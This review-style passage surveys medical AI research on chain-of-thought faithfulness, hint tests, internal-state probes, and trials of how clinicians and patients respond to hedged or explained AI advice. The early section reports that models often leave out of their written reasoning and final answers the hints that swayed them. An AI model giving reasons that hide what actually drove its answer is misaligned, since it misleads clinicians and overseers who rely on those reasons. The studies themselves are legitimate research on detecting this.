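In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model processes information along many paths at once, so any readable summary leaves things out, possibly including the hint. The written steps could still have helped produce the answer.

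They tested this by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, where $c_h$ doesn't mention the hint. With $p$ as the probability of the hinted option,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers delete the hint from the question but keep the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 10% with the original question and reasoning. If it rises to 40% when only the reasoning changes, the reasoning alone raised the probability by 30 percentage points. If the reasoning merely justified an answer the model had already settled on, the probability would stay at 10%.

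Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on non-medical questions that came with hints. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, it had an indirect effect above zero in all three models, meaning that it influenced the answer at least partly through the reasoning. When the hint was hidden in metadata that directly revealed the answer, most of its effect generally bypassed the reasoning.

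Another of their arguments is weaker. They had each model answer the same question many times and counted how often at least one reply mentioned the hint. For the small model Gemma-3-4B, the figure was close to 90% with 16 replies, which they interpret as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space. But more replies can only raise the chance of at least one mention. If each reply independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 replies would reach 89%, and a patient or doctor normally reads only one reply.

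The automated judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other analyses on texts that contained no word of the hint, and the conclusions held.

The reply shows that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that its stated reasoning had no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues concede in the 2026 version that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but answer only that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. This doesn't address the objection that the tests may not measure unfaithfulness at all. Their use of redundancy has a similar problem. They describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", and conclude that the step had little effect. But the step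 may have been one of several routes the model used to reach the answer, as with the three signs of a heart attack.

For a clinician, an explanation that omits something that influenced the answer can be as bad as one that had no effect on the answer. If a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter shapes the model's reasoning, and that reasoning produces the answer, Zaman and Srivastava's test would detect that the reasoning had a causal role. The doctor would still not know that the diagnosis came from the letter. Zaman and Srivastava's result is more useful to developers, who can sometimes correct an answer by correcting the reasoning that leads to it.

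Which text the doctor sees also matters. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models hints on 498 general questions. When a hint changed the answer, each model mentioned it in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A mention in the working text doesn't prove that the model attributed its choice to the hint, but someone who sees only the final answer, as many chatbot users do, would usually see no mention. The rates also depend on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

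### Reading a medical model's internal states

Researchers who have the model itself can look for doubt in its internal states without relying on what it writes. A linear probe is the simplest tool. For an internal state $h$, it computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from training on answers whose correctness is known. One way to choose $w$ is to subtract the average state before wrong answers from the average state before right ones.

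*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses such probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions. Changing the specialty lowered AUROC by only about 0.03, while changing the style, for example from examination prose to a patient's everyday language, lowered it by about 0.10. Results on other question collections were uneven, which resembles the radiology results, where classifiers trained on internal states lost most of their advantage on new collections. A more complex, non-linear probe did not perform meaningfully better. The paper concludes that a probe is not yet sufficient as a safety check by itself.

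*Reverse Probing* (2026) looks for unsupported statements in existing clinical summaries. It runs each summary through a model, records the model's internal states and output probabilities, and trains a classifier to recognize the patterns that accompany unsupported words. One of the most stable signals was how much the account of the patient's hospital stay shifted the model's predictions. The signs of uncertainty were spread across many parts of the model. The method took under 20 minutes, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that generate new text.

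Both results are correlations. A probe can find information that the model never uses, just as a doctor can read a patient's age from an X-ray taken for a broken rib. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the model's internal state and observe the output. They could push the state towards "wrong", for example, and see whether the model's stated confidence drops. A push of equal size in a random direction would serve as the control, since any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

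Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more specific features. These programs rewrite each internal state as a much longer list with nearly all entries zero, and are trained so that the original state can be rebuilt from the few that remain. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable concept, such as fluid around the lung. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to find out what an entry means. Researchers can collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, or they can change its value and see what the model does. They can use the second method to test a label suggested by the first.

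*PSF-Med* (2026) applies this technique to MedGemma-4B to study why its answers about medical images change when the question is rephrased. The researchers chose layer 17 because its states best predicted whether an answer would flip. At that layer, about 77 of roughly 16,000 features are active for each token. A feature that predicts a flip may not cause it. The autoencoder also came from a general Gemma model, although it reconstructed MedGemma's states closely.

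Work on radiology reports has gone further towards intervention. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) aimed to interpret such a model's features and use them to steer its output. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) chose features by changing them one at a time while the model wrote reports, then using an automated score of clinical errors to find which type of error each feature controlled.

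Manipulating the feature directly is a stronger test than prediction, but this experiment concerns errors in the report. A feature that reduces false findings doesn't necessarily represent doubt, and changing it doesn't show whether the model's stated reasons are the ones it used. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the feature for a finding the model cites, such as fluid around the lung, and see whether the diagnosis changes along with the description.

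## How clinicians and patients respond to expressed uncertainty

A calibrated confidence estimate or a faithful explanation helps a patient only if it leads the person reading it to a better decision. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to see different versions of a model's advice and comparing their decisions. Readers can err by following wrong advice, called overreliance, or by rejecting right advice, called underreliance. A hedge that reduces one of these errors can easily increase the other.

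### Answers that open with a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023, which were right on four of the eight questions. In one of these groups, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". All participants could search the internet.

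| Group | Accuracy, all questions | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 75% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 69% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 58% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", raised participants' accuracy by nine percentage points compared with the same AI answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", produced a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. Participants who never saw the AI's answers were the most accurate, but that result depends on how often the AI was wrong.

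The last column, which is not from the study, estimates how often the AI would have to be right for its users to do as well as people without it. People who saw the unhedged answers did 10.6 points better than people without the AI when it was right, and 31.7 points worse when it was wrong. These gains and losses cancel out if the AI is right 75% of the time, or 58% of the time with first-person hedges. The estimate assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, although they would probably come to trust it more.

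Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. Any benefit must have come from making people more careful. People who saw first-person hedges also caught more of the wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges). People who saw impersonal hedges caught 32.8% of the unhedged wrong answers, so their extra caution seems to have been limited to the hedged answers.

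Hedging every answer is useful when half of the answers are wrong, but it could do harm when most are right. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% where the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% where the AI was right. At these rates, if an AI got 90 of 100 questions right and hedged every answer, its users would correct about 1.5 more errors but abandon about 10.5 more right answers. If the AI discriminated perfectly and hedged only the ten wrong answers, its users would correct the same number of errors without abandoning any more right answers.

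Kim and colleagues compared results by whether the AI was right only in an exploratory analysis, with just four questions of each kind. The estimates of overall accuracy have standard errors of seven to nine points. Kim and colleagues also excluded 252 of 656 responses under rules set in advance. The participants were answering set questions, not asking about their own symptoms.

People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to choose the weaker, impersonal wording or no hedges at all.

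### The strength of the wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used non-medical questions to measure how often people relied on an answer, depending on the answer's opening phrase. People relied on it 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figure was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which makes no claim about certainty, so people seem to treat an answer without a hedge as fairly confident. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences, such as 52% for "pretty sure" and 68% for "fairly sure", are therefore unreliable.

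Hedging the medical answers had a much weaker effect, and people in the first-person group still agreed with 73% of them. The two experiments differ in several ways, one of which is that the medical answers included an explanation and links. These may have restored some of the confidence that the opening hedge removed, so a hedge in the first line may not be enough if the rest of the answer sounds authoritative.

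Uncertainty wording works best when it matches the model's own confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence, and found that readers' confidence was less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, although readers' confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the model's.

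That result is encouraging because the examination studies found that many models have an internal signal that is more useful than their stated confidence. But the study measured what readers believed about an answer, so it doesn't show whether they would have made better medical decisions. The researchers also applied the selection rule to responses they had already collected.

### One score, an argument map or highlighted words

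A single uncertainty score for a whole answer doesn't show which steps are uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They recruited 275 people online, randomly assigned them to one of four displays, and excluded 83 for failing screening or attention checks. That left 192 US residents with at least an undergraduate degree and no medical job, 48 for each display. Everyone saw the same eight answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of them wrong, and could open the links in an answer or search the web.

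One group was shown no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar showing the model's stated confidence in the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with words of lower token probability shaded in red.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
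|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Argument diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

(A table in the paper gives slightly different agreement rates.)

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with an increase of about six points for both right and wrong answers. This result is only just statistically significant and is one of many the researchers tested, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, shading made people trust the AI more but didn't help them judge when to trust it.

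The reason is unclear, but a wrong answer may look reliable because most words in a fluent answer have a high token probability and so are left unshaded. Some participants did use the shading to decide what to check.

The argument diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no expression of uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. But accuracy did not improve, so the data are also consistent with false reassurance.

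The scores may be the main problem. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates, to reflect current models, which are often overconfident when wrong. They also balanced the questions by both correctness and the size of the uncertainty. No display can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the scores behind it don't distinguish them. The experiment is a fair test of what users would get today, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a well-calibrated score.

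### Confidence signals for clinicians

Clinicians have more knowledge than patients to check a model's advice against, but they don't necessarily use the advice well. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease. Bean, Payne and colleagues report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that the radiologists did no better with these probabilities than without them, and that the AI alone did better than the radiologists in either case.

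Wrong advice from a language model can worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians trained in AI could choose whether to consult a model's recommendations. One group received error-free recommendations, and the other received recommendations that included errors. The group that received errors scored roughly 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group.

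Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to work through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult if they wished. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two warnings:

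- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations.
- A numerical accuracy rating for each case, with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Red marked a rating below the benchmark accuracy and orange a rating above it.

Reviewers graded the physicians' reasoning against an expert marking scheme without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

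This is the most direct evidence so far that a signal of doubt can improve physicians' use of a language model. The comparison was randomised and used a recent model, but it is reported in a preprint and the interval is wide. The physicians saw both warnings together, so the trial can't show whether the case-by-case rating added anything to the general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues' randomly placed hedges suggest that a general reminder might have a considerable effect by itself.

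The signal also came from other models, not from ChatGPT's stated confidence. This design is sensible because a second model may catch an error that the first repeats with confidence. But the result is weak evidence of what would happen if ChatGPT reported its own certainty. As with any ensemble, the signal would also miss an error that all the models share.

The gain would likely be smaller in a clinic. If the score averages all six cases and the warnings helped only on the three with flawed advice, the gain on those three was about 15 points. If one recommendation in ten were flawed, instead of one in two, the average gain would fall to 1.5 points. Warnings about good advice could reduce it further, and physicians who see many of these may learn to ignore warnings.

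### Explanations beside wrong advice

Many people hope that explanations can serve the same purpose as confidence scores by letting clinicians spot faulty reasoning. The best-known test with clinicians used an image classifier. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see the AI's predictions with or without coloured maps of the image regions that had influenced those predictions. Some predictions came from a model deliberately biased, for example, to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

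Clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI. Ordinary AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with explanatory maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding the maps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An explanation can help physicians accept correct AI advice without helping them reject incorrect advice. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, studied 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some of the advice marked the suspicious region of the patient's X-ray, and some came with similar images from other patients instead. When the advice was right, physicians correctly diagnosed 92.8% of cases with the marked region and 85.3% with the comparison images. When it was wrong, they correctly diagnosed 23.6% with the marked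 region and 26.1% with the comparison images.

Written explanations from a language model give clinicians more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomised 101 US radiologists to one of four groups. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed their diagnoses in their own words. The control group had no help, while the other three groups each saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in a different format.

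| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and explained | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

A ranked list of possible diagnoses expresses doubt in a form that medical schools teach doctors to use. It still helped less than step-by-step reasons. According to the trade article *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, the list also increased the risk of following wrong suggestions, while the step-by-step format supported more appropriate reliance. This may be because five well-argued possibilities give a radiologist more wrong answers that sound plausible.

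Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. Part of the advantage could come from GPT-4's diagnoses, which were right on 16 of the 20 cases in the step-by-step version and 15 in the version without explanation. One case is five percentage points, and the radiologists' scores in these two groups differed by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds, the difference was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (−0.9 to 14.9). A cleaner test would show every group the same diagnoses and vary only the accompanying text.

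Better decisions also don't show that the reasons were faithful. In one published example, a woman has a mass in a blind eye and tumours in the liver, and GPT-4 correctly diagnoses a melanoma of the eye that has spread. Every finding it cites, including the scan results, appears in the written case description. The explanation could organise those facts helpfully for a radiologist even if GPT-4 didn't use the image. Whether it used the image may not matter for the radiologist's decision, but it would matter in a hospital where nobody has yet written down what the scan shows.

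One plausible reason the trials reach different conclusions is that they used different types of explanation. A radiologist can compare the claim in a written step with the scan, whereas a coloured map contains no claim about the patient, which leaves a clinician little to disagree with. The trials also differed in their tasks and error rates. Jabbour and colleagues built a model with systematic errors, while GPT-4's mistakes occurred naturally and may have been easier to notice. Written reasons have a better record than coloured maps, but it is too early to say that they protect clinicians from wrong advice.

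### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients usually have no scan or textbook to check an answer against, and they must also decide what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues studied this in a preregistered trial in *Nature Medicine*, randomly assigning 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

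Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

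Information was lost both when users wrote to the models and when they used the replies. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important details in their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. Users then left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

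Expressed uncertainty might help with the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were relevant. Users named 1.3 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than the models' unsorted suggestions. They might have chosen better if they had known that one condition was far more likely or far more dangerous than another.

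The trial can't confirm that overconfident wording caused the poor results, because Bean and colleagues did not measure how certain the models sounded or vary it between groups. The only evidence is anecdotal. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Missing details and ignored suggestions already explain much of the gap.

The researchers asked users how confident they were, and users tended to be more confident when they chose the right action. On average, users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group, and users of Command R+ were less confident. By this measure, the chatbots did not inflate users' confidence.

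Omitting one detail can change a model's advice. Two GPT-4o users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised that user to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking the second user how the headache began would have been more useful than hedging the advice.

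The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but the models' examination scores did not predict how well people would do with them, so higher scores alone are not a reason to expect better results from users. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results poorly predicted those of real people, which is a reason for caution about studies of expressed uncertainty that rely on simulated users.

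### Evidence from clinics

Clinics have used AI output to decide which cases a person should see, mostly with image classifiers rather than language models. Their experience shows that abstention burdens staff and patients in ways that a simulation leaves out. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed clinics in Thailand that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system did not grade poor-quality photographs, a simple form of abstention, and rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first months of use. Nurses then had to retake the photograph or send the patient to a specialist, sometimes when they could see no sign of disease themselves. For some patients, the nearest specialist was a long journey away.

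The evidence from breast screening is stronger. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomised about 80,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the AI group, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings.

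This shows that a model's score can safely direct radiologists' attention, but the score measured risk rather than uncertainty. The software could give a mammogram a 10 with high confidence. A system that routed cases by uncertainty would select the ones it could not score confidently, whether their risk appeared high or low. At least one radiologist also read each mammogram in the trial, so the software never made the final decision.

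Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red light. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study.

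The lights resemble those in Qazi and colleagues' trial but mean something different. Red warned that the clinician's plan might be seriously wrong, without showing how likely the model was to be mistaken. A confident warning and a doubtful one about the same danger would look the same, and the study did not compare the tool with a version that distinguished them. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

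No field study appears to have measured how expressed uncertainty affects patient outcomes. Such a study would have to give clinicians in a hospital the same model with and without its stated confidence, assign the two versions at random, and follow the patients. The closest evidence is the 7.6-point gain on written cases, in which no patients were treated.

Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose clinicians with ordinary advice make a harmful error in 2% of visits, and a good confidence signal would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 11,000 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each clinician saw many patients, because a clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. That is a lot of visits, but the Kenyan study covered more.

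### Case reports of harm

A case report describes what happened to one patient, so it can show that a kind of harm is possible but not how common it is. Nobody counts the people who asked a similar question and came to no harm. Doctors are also more likely to publish a striking case than an ordinary one.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and came to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning.

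That reply included a vague hedge, "context matters," but this is true of almost any medical question, and the man would not have learned from it that the substance was poisonous to eat. Without the original conversation, we can't know whether he saw a clearer warning and ignored it.

In another report, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024), a man had double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT about it before he went to hospital. The cause of the double vision was a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain, which can precede a stroke. According to the title, ChatGPT caused the delay, but a single case can't show whether he would have gone to hospital sooner without it or searched the web and waited just as long.
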